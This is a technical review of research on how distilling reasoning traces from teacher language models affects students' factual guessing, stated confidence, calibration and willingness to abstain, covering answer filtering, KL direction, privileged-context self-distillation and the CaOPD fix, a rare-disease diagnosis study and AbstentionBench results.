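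The stage of training also matters. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall in students that started from random parameters. Teachers can evidently pass on facts to an untrained student, and the trade-off appeared only once the student had learned the easier facts. The difference also shrank after He and colleagues put every student through ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The student trained on text alone fell to 53.3% on TriviaQA, while the student of the 13-billion-parameter teacher stayed at 54.1%. DeepSeek's students had finished pre-training before training on traces, so they resemble the mid-training case more closely. All these scores count correct answers and don't measure how often a student would have abstained.

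### Copying how the teacher writes

Before reasoning models existed, developers had noticed that a model could learn another's style without gaining its knowledge. In 2023 many of them fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the practice in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters found these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmark tasks that the training data barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT. Accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark improved with examples aimed at that kind of question, but not with broad imitation data.

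Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had copied ChatGPT's style but not its factuality, and that the style had misled the raters. The result fits Schulman's prediction, made the same spring, about models trained on ChatGPT's output. It supports the claim that tone transfers without the knowledge behind it, but it does not show that training changed how readily the students assert facts, because the study mainly measured ratings and accuracy, and a base model shown a question usually continues with some answer anyway.

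Teachers write phrases such as "Wait, let me verify" in their reasoning traces and then check a step, but a student can learn to write the phrase without learning to check. *Distillation Traps and Guards* describes students that reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check, and switched to a wrong answer. Given the same unfinished text, the teacher kept the correct answer in 89% to 95% of cases. The students' expressions of doubt didn't track whether the answer was doubtful. A student could likewise learn to write a hesitant trace and then state its answer without hesitation.

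Those students are an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately made their teachers hard to distil. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them both for correct answers and for text to which a much smaller model assigned low probability. The altered Gemma teacher scored 79.1% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, about the same as before, but its student's score fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. Ordinary teachers do not cause drops this large, so the failures show what students can pick up but not how often they do.

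### How filtering removes every example of giving up

The worked example with 100 questions showed that a filter for correct answers removes the teacher's abstentions along with its mistakes. The filter can also make a teacher that knows little look knowledgeable.

Suppose a developer asks a teacher model 100 questions about obscure facts and samples 16 responses to each. For every question, the teacher answers correctly 5% of the time, answers incorrectly 55% of the time, and gives up 40% of the time.

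| | Responses written | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | 880 | 0 |
| Gives up | 640 | 0 |

The teacher did not know most of the answers and often said so, but the resulting data contains only its correct answers. Each response has a 5% chance of being correct, so the chance that none of the 16 is correct is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. About 56 of the 100 questions therefore keep at least one response, and the student trains on lucky guesses that look the same as knowledge. Sampling more responses makes this worse, because the teacher gets more chances to guess correctly on questions it cannot answer.

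The filter affects endings much more than the reasoning before them. It keeps traces that include an abandoned method, a calculation marked as wrong, or a fact marked as uncertain, as long as the final answer is right. Students therefore see many traces that abandon an approach, but none that end without an answer. A student might learn to always end with an answer, even when its trace expresses plenty of doubt.

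This lesson does little harm for most of the data, because a competition problem has an answer and a student that keeps trying will sometimes find it. But thinking longer about Benedict's location will not help a student that never stored it. If students learn to finish with an answer in mathematics and then also do so when asked for a birthplace, traces could increase unsupported assertions even if they contained no unknown facts. The first premise would then matter less than the imitation argument implies. But a student may instead learn to finish only the kinds of problem it practiced on.

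The habit may also have causes other than filtering. In *OpenThoughts*, their 2025 account of the collection, Guha, Marten and colleagues report that none of the filtering methods they tried gave a significant improvement, and they left answer filtering out of the final recipe. Students of that collection are therefore trained on some wrong answers, and on any responses in which the teacher gave up. If they abstain as rarely as students of filtered data, the habit probably comes from a teacher that seldom gives up. The cleanest test would be to train two students on one teacher's responses to the same questions, one on all the responses and the other on only the correct ones, and count how often each abstains on facts that neither had stored.

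### What a single response hides

A teacher can also be unsure without giving up, like the earlier one that gave one county 60% and another 40%. A single written response hides that split. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* sets the objective of matching all the teacher's responses beside that of training on one sample:

$$-\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,\log p_S(y \mid x) \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\log p_S(y^{*} \mid x)$$

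The sum on the left runs over every response $y$ that the teacher might give to prompt $x$, while the right side includes only the sampled response $y^{*}$. If the student trains on $y^{*}$ for long enough, it can lower its loss by giving that response all the probability, even though the teacher spread its probability over several responses.

Sampling more responses quickly makes it likely that the student's training data includes both counties. With one response, the data includes only one. With three, the chance that all name the same county is $0.6^3 + 0.4^3$, or 28%, and with five it is 9%.

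The paper tested the idea by distilling GPT-2, a model from 2019, into a smaller version called DistilGPT2, using questions about biomedicine. It trained ten students, and their answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. In a later comparison, using five teacher responses per question instead of one raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in a space of sentence meanings. The students' variability also followed the teacher's more closely, with $R^2$ rising from 0.07 to 0.14. Both improvements are modest, and the second still leaves most of the teacher's variation unexplained.

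In another experiment in the same paper, however, twenty students trained from the same starting parameters on the same teacher responses, and their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. The paper describes the difference as negligible. Single-response training therefore doesn't always narrow a student's distribution, but it is unknown whether it does so in a modern student trained on 6,000-token traces.

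Some of the spread should also survive. Suppose the student sees one response for each of 1,000 small towns that it cannot tell apart. The responses name many different counties, and the student learns this variety even though it saw only one answer per town. By the averaging result, it should spread its guesses about an unfamiliar town in roughly the same way. But it does not learn that the teacher was unsure about a *particular* town. It also never sees that uncertainty in words, because each response states a county without hedging.

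DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem but filtered them by answer, so the ones it kept differ only in how they reach the same answer. OpenThoughts3 samples up to 16 responses per question and doesn't filter them by answer, so it should preserve more of the variation in the larger model's answers.

### Imitated guesses and inherited guesses

In the original argument, the teacher has stored the facts it states, and a statement becomes a guess only when the student imitates it. But a trace may also contain the teacher's own guesses. In that case, the student learns the teacher's existing habit of guessing, and the gap in knowledge between them is not the cause.

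There are good reasons to expect teachers to guess. Vempala, presenting theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others, starts with pre-training. Any language model can be used to test whether statements are valid, by labeling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Their theorem is that a model trained only on valid text hallucinates at least twice as often as this test errs on a mixture of half true and half false statements, apart from two corrections. If the test errs on 20% of the mixture, the model would hallucinate at least 40% of the time before the corrections. One correction depends on how many of the possible statements are valid, and the other on the model's calibration error. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would not hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, and pre-training pushes calibration error toward zero.

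Later training could remove the guessing, but not if it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error, a practice Vempala criticizes. The reward DeepSeek used on problems with checkable answers does this. Its algorithm scores each response by subtracting the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 responses is a lucky guess that gets a reward of 1, and the other 15 get 0. The lucky guess scores +3.9, and each of the others scores −0.26, whether it was wrong or admitted ignorance. Training then makes guessing more likely and admitting ignorance less likely. If no response is right, they all get the same reward, and training strengthens none of them.

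R1's results on SimpleQA suggest that inherited guesses could be common for obscure facts. Yao and colleagues found that R1 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, so that is the largest share on which it could know something the student doesn't. Even if it had abstained on half of the rest, it would have answered about 36% of the questions incorrectly. On facts this obscure, a trace from R1 would contain a false claim more often than a true one that only the teacher could support. SimpleQA is unusually hard, and the facts in real traces are probably more familiar, which would make imitated guessing more common relative to inherited guesses.

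The mid-training study suggests the same for a different teacher. The facts its student had not learned were concentrated among those the teacher was least certain of. But by the end of pre-training, the student was also still missing about a third of the facts the teacher was most certain of, so imitated guesses are possible as well.

The overconfident students in *Distillation Traps and Guards* may have inherited their guessing in this way, but the paper offers this only as a hypothesis. The researchers inspected failures of students whose teachers they had deliberately made hard to distil. They picked out some cases by hand, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find more like them. They did not compare teachers that guess with teachers that abstain, so they can't tell whether the students inherited a habit of guessing or were damaged by training on these unusual teachers.

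The same paper measures more directly how unreliable ordinary teachers can be. It sampled responses from the student and compared how favorably distillation would score right and wrong answers to the same question. With a Qwen student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 8 billion, a wrong response scored better than a right one on 36% to 39% of mathematics problems. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the figure was 60%, and it rose to 66% with a larger teacher of 32 billion. These misrankings matter most for on-policy distillation, which uses such scores as its training signal. Each score is a sum over all the words in a response, so differences in length may account for part of the result.

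Researchers have tested whether students pick up their teachers' errors in particular, in work outside factual question answering. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 networks on images, audio and small amounts of text. They measured how often each student agreed with its teacher, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong, and subtracted the agreement of a control network that had never seen the teacher's predictions. Where distillation clearly made the student more like its teacher, agreement often rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers.

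Some of that asymmetry may arise because agreement has more room to rise on inputs the teacher gets wrong. If a control network already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, distillation can add at most 5 points in the first group but 60 in the second. The language models in the study were also tiny and trained on Shakespeare. The method would still carry over well to factual questions. If a distilled student gives the same false county as its teacher much more often than a comparable model that never saw the teacher's output, the student has inherited at least some of the teacher's errors.

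The two kinds of guessing should also respond differently to changes in the training data:

| Change | Imitated guessing | Inherited guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Use a teacher that knows more | Increases | Decreases |
| Use a teacher that abstains when unsure | Continues | Decreases |
| Remove false claims from the traces | Continues | Decreases, but lucky guesses remain |
| Remove claims that the student cannot recall | Decreases | Decreases |
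| Use a copy of the student as the teacher | Disappears | Continues |

A larger teacher could therefore make a student better or worse, depending on which kind of guessing dominates. The contrast is greatest when developers show the teacher the correct answer before it writes the trace, because the teacher then has less need to guess, but the student has even less basis for what it learns to write. Checking the traces for false statements would not catch this problem, since every statement in them might be correct.

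## When the teacher sees evidence the student will not have

Researchers can control what is in a model's prompt more easily than what the model has stored. A teacher and a student differ in thousands of stored facts at once, and training the student on a fact may teach it that fact. But if the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution and the student's does not, researchers know exactly what information the teacher has and the student lacks. This extra material is called privileged information, and it corresponds to the hidden knowledge $h$ in the averaging derivation. If students copy a teacher's certainty without the grounds for it, they should do so in this setting.

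### One model as both teacher and student

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy self-distillation, in which one model plays both student and teacher. The student gets only the question $x$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher also gets some context $z$ in its prompt and scores the response token by token. The two share essentially the same memory, so the context is the teacher's only real advantage.

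The prompt tells the model to end each response with a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is, such as "Confidence: 0.85". Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The sum covers every token, including those in the confidence number. A teacher that can see the solution has good reason to write a number near 1. The student learns to write the same number without seeing the solution.

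Zhang and colleagues used two versions of the method. SDFT (Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning) puts a correct response from the data set in the teacher's prompt. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) lets the student answer several times and gives the teacher one of the attempts that passed a correctness check.

### Three propositions about borrowed confidence

Let $R = 1$ if a response is correct. The student's success rate on a question $x$ is $\mu(x) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid x)$, and the teacher's is $\mu_T(x, z) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid x, z)$. A calibrated student would state a confidence of $\mu(x)$.

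The first proposition is that nobody can work out the teacher's success rate from the question alone. Suppose half of the possible contexts help, raising the teacher's success rate to 70%, and the other half mislead it, lowering the rate to 10%. A student that cannot see the context does best by predicting the average, 40%, which is also its own success rate. It is then off by 30 points every time. In general, the smallest possible squared error is

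$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z) - g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z) \mid X)\bigr] > 0$$

This holds only if the context contains information about success that the question does not. If a question always comes with the same solution, $x$ must represent what the student can recognize about the question, as it did for Benedict.

The second proposition is that useful context lowers entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a distribution is. For a response $A$,

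$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X) < H(A \mid X)$$

where $I(A; Z \mid X)$ is the information that the context adds about the response. That much is a standard identity. Zhang and colleagues go on to argue that the student must become just as certain to match its teacher, and this step depends on the direction of the divergence. As Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explain, forward KL pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL, used here, pushes it to settle on one option.

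For a single choice between answers, the difference is easy to calculate. Under forward KL, the best student plays the teacher's average, as before. If context $z$ occurs with frequency $w_z$ and leads the teacher to probabilities $q_z$, the best student under reverse KL is instead

$$p_{\text{reverse}}(a) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_z w_z \log q_z(a)\Bigr)$$

Suppose 70% of a group of towns are in county A and 30% are in county B, and the student cannot tell the towns apart. The teacher puts 99% probability on whichever county its context names. Forward KL leaves the student at about 70% for county A, which matches the true share. Reverse KL takes it to 86%, or to 94% if the teacher puts 99.9% on the named county. If the towns were evenly split, both losses would leave the student at 50%, so reverse KL exaggerates an existing imbalance. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation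 for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives that forward KL can even make a student less certain in states where the privileged context gives the teacher a large advantage.

The third proposition concerns selection. Developers do not choose contexts at random; they supply correct solutions. In the example above, they would use only the helpful contexts, so the teacher would succeed 70% of the time and the student 40%. On average over such contexts,

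$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

The proof assumes that the contexts never lower the teacher's average success rate on a question and sometimes raise it, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proposition is still the most useful of the three because it gives the direction of the error. To apply it to stated confidence, we must also assume that the number the teacher writes rises with its success rate.

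The direction of the divergence hardly matters for that number. If the teacher writes 1.0 regardless of the context, a student that minimizes either loss will do the same.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two tasks. In one, the model answers multiple-choice chemistry questions, such as which molecule a given product was made from. In the other, it picks the right software tool for a request and fills in the tool's settings. Each cell below gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percent, and the resulting gap.

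| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

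Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the propositions predict. Accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight. By this measure, the distilled models were less overconfident than the models they started from. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened the gap, which contradicts their own figures.

After SDFT, Qwen3-8B was still badly calibrated. It chose the wrong tool or settings 32.4% of the time, yet its stated confidence averaged 99.6%. Even if it had been 100% confident every time it was right, its confidence when wrong must have averaged almost 99%. Its stated confidence therefore doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

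If the imitation argument is right, the rise should extend beyond the training task, because the argument's third premise is that the readiness to assert carries over to new questions. Zhang and colleagues come close to testing this by training with SDFT on one task and measuring on the other, where the student has less to gain in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened in all four cases, but by less than a point in three of them. Changes that small are weak evidence, especially on the tool task, where the accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test set of only 68 requests. The change was clear for Olmo when it trained on tools and then answered chemistry questions. Its stated confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%.

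Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute any of this to the teacher's extra evidence. The first is that the correct response SDFT shows the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0" in the example that Zhang and colleagues print. The teacher may copy that number, and the student would then learn it even if the rest of the context were useless. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) supports this reading, since it finds that a student's stated confidence follows whatever confidence label it trained on, even on questions outside the training domain.

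Models trained without an informed teacher were about as miscalibrated as those trained with one. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, which rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. GRPO's calibration error was slightly higher than SDPO's on three of the four combinations of model and task, and slightly lower on the fourth. Both models also stated confidence of 83% or more before any of this training began, so much of their overconfidence has another cause.

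### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's record

The first proposition suggests a fix. If the best the student can do is state its own success rate, developers can measure that rate and train the student to state it. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called CaOPD (Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation). The student answers each question eight times without the context, and a checker marks the answers. If three are right, the target confidence is 0.375. CaOPD substitutes that number for the confidence in the student's response and for any confidence in the teacher's context, then trains with the same loss as before.

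The table gives the calibration error with and without this change.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

Accuracy never fell by more than half a point, and on the tool task it sometimes rose by four points or more. So a student can learn its reasoning from an informed teacher and its confidence from its own results. On chemistry, though, Qwen3-8B swung from overconfident to underconfident under SDFT with CaOPD, with a stated confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%. On tools, its average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but the calibration error of 0.228 shows that its confidence on individual requests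 was often wrong.

CaOPD's calibration gains also transferred unevenly between tasks. Qwen3-8B trained with CaOPD on tool use had a calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 for plain SDFT. When the model was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, CaOPD reduced the error only from 0.329 to 0.307, and the model stated 95.4% confidence on tool requests that it got right 64.7% of the time.

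How much computation CaOPD adds to training depends on the method it is built on. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so CaOPD only has to check them. SDFT samples one, so CaOPD adds eight. Using fewer samples takes less computation but makes the confidence target too coarse. With one sample, the target is always 0 or 1, and the student goes back to stating extreme confidence. The finished model needs no extra computation because it writes its confidence in a single response, whereas estimating confidence by repeated sampling would multiply the computation for every query.

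CaOPD also needs a way to tell whether an answer is right. For tasks without a checker, Zhang and colleagues count how often the student agrees with an answer written by the informed teacher. This worked almost as well as using a checker for Qwen3-8B under SDFT, with calibration errors of 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tools.

CaOPD does not change the prose of a response. One test request was for the text of Proverbs 18:24 from an online Bible service. The SDFT model and the CaOPD model both added optional settings that the reference answer leaves out, and both introduced their choice with the same unhedged sentence. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10, but a user who read only the sentence could not have told the models apart. CaOPD therefore corrects only the confidence stated in the last few tokens. The argument about reasoning traces concerns flat statements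 inside the text, and CaOPD leaves those as the informed teacher would write them.

### Citing a diagnosis that only the teacher saw

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) is closer to ordinary reasoning distillation, with a separate teacher and SFT on fixed traces. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It was given 18,388 published descriptions of patients with rare diseases, each with the correct diagnosis, and wrote out reasoning that led from the symptoms to the disease. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained to produce those traces from the patient descriptions alone.

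The teacher had instructions to save the diagnosis for the end, but it often mentioned the diagnosis earlier, in sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" ("ground truth" means the correct label). Singh and colleagues trained one student on the traces as written and another on traces from which a text filter had deleted these phrases. They then tested both students on 2,000 new patients with 250 diseases. They also tested the teacher on these patients, this time without showing it the diagnosis.

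In 33.9% of its responses, the unfiltered student wrote that the ground truth was a particular disease, although it had never been shown the ground truth. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those responses, and in about three quarters of these errors it also gave that disease as its final diagnosis. The uninformed teacher never used the phrase, so the student picked it up from the traces. Singh and colleagues searched for only one family of phrases and may have missed others, so 33.9% is a lower bound.

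| What the unfiltered student wrote | Patients | Unfiltered student right | Filtered student right | Teacher right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase with the correct disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| All patients | 2,000 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |

Taking correct and wrong phrases together, the student was right in about 11% of the cases where it claimed to know the ground truth and 20.5% of the cases where it made no such claim. Its diagnoses were therefore less reliable when they came with the claim, though a reader would assume they were more reliable.

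It is less clear how much harm the phrase did. The patients for whom the unfiltered student named a wrong ground truth were also harder for the other two models. The filtered student, which almost never used the phrase, did 11 points worse on these patients than on those in the first row, while the unfiltered student did 18 points worse. Difficulty may therefore explain more than half of the unfiltered student's drop, although Singh and colleagues caution that such comparisons are only descriptive, since the student's own output defines the groups.

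The comparison is cleaner over all patients, where filtering raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The filtered student made about 48 more correct diagnoses among patients for whom the unfiltered student had named a wrong ground truth, 19 more among those for whom it had not used the phrase, and 20 fewer among those for whom it had named the right one.

The filter also changed how the student wrote. The figures are average counts of set phrases per response.

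| | Unfiltered student | Filtered student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-corrections ("wait", "actually") | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Expressions of uncertainty ("could be") | 4.53 | 2.12 | 4.09 |
| Confident assertions ("the diagnosis is") | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The filtered student expressed uncertainty less than half as often as the unfiltered one and made confident assertions about 60% more often. It was still wrong for about four patients in five. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the lost hedging was the unfiltered student arguing with a ground truth it had made up. More simply, filtering can keep the teacher's confident claims, which would not make the student cautious. In the trace about nemaline myopathy, the filter deletes the sentence that mentions the ground truth but keeps the next claim, that the symptoms fit well within this diagnosis. The teacher was sure of this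 because it had read the answer, but the filtered trace no longer shows that.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, noticed the same thing in mathematics. After on-policy self-distillation, students that saw only the question referred to "the given solution". The paper does not count how often this happened, but it examines where it might come from. Where teacher and student disagreed strongly, Du and colleagues let the teacher continue the student's text. Within 16 tokens, they found 507 explicit references to the private material and only 64 signs that the teacher was correcting a mistake. A student can therefore pick up such references even when it writes the training text itself.

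### Traces with the doubt left out

Singh and colleagues did not train a comparison student on traces from a teacher without access to the diagnosis, so their results cannot show whether seeing it made the traces more certain overall. Kim, Luo and colleagues made that comparison in mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. They chose 100 problems that the model solved on one eighth to one half of its attempts, varied what they put in its prompt, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

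| In the prompt besides the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The number of doubt words fell mostly because the responses were shorter, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5. A teacher with the full solution has little to be unsure about and writes accordingly.

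Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on responses written without help lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. On MATH500, an easier set, the second kind of training cut accuracy from 92.2% to 65.5%. A filter for correct answers would have kept every response in both sets. The second kind of training taught the student to write like a model with the solution in its prompt, but it is hard to say whether the lack of expressed doubt or the shorter length caused the drop, because a student that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens has less room to find its mistakes.

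These experiments do not show that informed teachers always harm students, or that the information itself causes the change in results. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained Qwen3 students with teachers that saw a worked solution and with otherwise identical teachers that saw only the problem. When the teacher used its thinking mode and the student answered without one, the students of the uninformed teachers scored 15 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 9 points higher at 8 billion. When the students could think first, the differences were small and mixed. *The Illusion of Certainty* lacks such a control. Robert and Qader include a comparison with empty or random context among the checks that self-distillation studies need. That comparison would show how much of the rise in stated confidence comes from the evidence and how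 much from the rest of the training.

### Missing context and missing memory

A teacher can write with certainty because it was shown the solution or because it has stored a fact that the student has not. Either way, the student trains on the teacher's words without the information that justified them. The rare-disease study shows that a student can learn to cite evidence it does not have. A teacher that relies on memory has no label to cite, but it might write "I recall that Benedict is in Hubbard County". A student could copy "I recall that" just as easily and use it about towns it has never stored, though none of these studies looked for this.

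Extra context differs from a larger model's knowledge in one way that probably makes the effect look too strong. The student always lacks the context, but it lacks only some of the facts a larger model knows. When both models know a fact, the teacher's confidence suits the student too. A student might also notice which facts it lacks, as Kang and colleagues found when the training labels gave it a reason to. Here the student lacks the context on every question, so it gets no practice at telling when it has the teacher's information and when it doesn't.

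The larger difference is that a student can learn facts. In the rare-disease study, the filtered student was right 13.3% of the time on the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases (a median of 7 per disease) and 29.8% of the time on the quarter with the most (a median of 59). The teacher, which had not trained on these cases, showed no significant trend. Some of the student's learning may be shallow. A simple word-matching search that returned the disease of the most similar training case was right 39.4% of the time, twice as often as the best model, so the student may have learned which words go with which disease. It would still have stored those associations and could use them on the next patient.

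If the teacher saw a blood test result that the patient description leaves out, no amount of such training would teach the student that result. The result belongs to one patient, so the student can learn at most how such tests usually turn out. If the student copies the teacher's certainty about both the test and Benedict, it will always be guessing about the test, but it will stop guessing about Benedict once it has seen Hubbard County often enough to store it.

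## How distilled reasoning models answer factual questions

According to the fourth premise, distilled students make more unsupported assertions than the same models did before distillation. Researchers can test this by comparing each released student with the model it came from. DeepSeek trained its 70-billion-parameter student from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Its students with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters came from base models without that tuning. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct therefore mixes the effects of distillation with those of instruction tuning that the student never had.

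### Abstention before and after training on traces

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two student models, each with the model it was trained from. One was DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, and the other was s1.1, whose developers trained Qwen2.5-32B Instruct on R1's traces for the 1,000 questions in s1K.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes both answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern recent events, or leave out information needed to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues made more of this last kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They count a response as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by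 admitting ignorance, asking for the missing detail or challenging the premise.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek's 70-billion student | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 | 43% | 80% |

DeepSeek's student gave a definite answer to 54% of the unanswerable questions, up from 34%, and s1.1 did so for 57%, up from 29%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly in both pairs. No stored fact could answer an unanswerable question, so nearly all of the extra answers are unsupported, and the fourth premise holds for this kind of question.

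A gap in knowledge between teacher and student is unlikely to be the main reason that abstention fell. When a problem omits the length of a ladder, R1 has no more information about it than its student. The student could still have learned to answer without grounds from other traces, which relied on knowledge it lacked. But that account predicts a weak effect at 70 billion parameters, where the student had stored most of what R1 had, and in s1.1, whose training data was mostly mathematics, and neither effect was weak. A habit of always ending with an answer fits both results better, because a student can learn it from traces that contain no unfamiliar facts. The habit also seems to take very little data to learn, since abstention fell more in s1.1 after about 1,000 examples than in DeepSeek's student after 800,000.

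The starting point matters too. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open series of models with a release after each stage of training. The stages are ordinary SFT on instructions, then preference training on comparisons between pairs of responses, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Stage | Abstention, 8 billion parameters | Abstention, 70 billion parameters |
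|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 49% |
| After SFT | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, close to the 49% for the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size. Training on traces therefore seems to have removed about as much abstention as instruction tuning normally adds. This suggests that DeepSeek's smaller students had less abstention to lose, because they started from base models. In *SEAT*, fine-tuning on new facts similarly made a model stop admitting ignorance.

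Ordinary SFT can reduce abstention even without reasoning traces, as the Tülu results show. On questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply during SFT, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of that kind. The data did include examples of declining other kinds of request, taken from the training half of one of the benchmark's datasets. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average abstention by one or two points, far less than SFT on traces did in the two students. However, Tülu's reinforcement learning was much less extensive than R1's.

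Part of the measured drop may come from how the researchers obtained the answers. They let each reasoning model think for up to 4,000 tokens, then closed the trace and added the words "Final Answer" for the model to continue from. This cue, which the instruction-tuned models did not get, may make a model less likely to write that the question lacks information.

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged which responses were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which do not write long reasoning traces. A 12% error rate would not produce gaps of 20 and 28 points unless the judge was much worse at recognizing abstentions by reasoning models.

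### More thinking, less abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of the students' reasoning. They cut off s1.1's traces after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and prompted it for a final answer. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable questions improved. Abstention on unanswerable ones generally fell, though it stayed about the same on one set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's student showed a similar pattern on two of the four mathematics and science sets. On the other two, it usually finished reasoning well before the limit, so raising the limit changed little.

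The model's parameters and the "Final Answer" cue were the same at every budget, so something in the longer traces must explain why abstention fell. After 512 tokens, the model may only have identified that a number is missing. With 4,096 tokens, it can try several numbers until one leads to an answer. Ortega and colleagues' analysis would then apply, because the made-up number stays in the text and the model can treat it as given in later steps.

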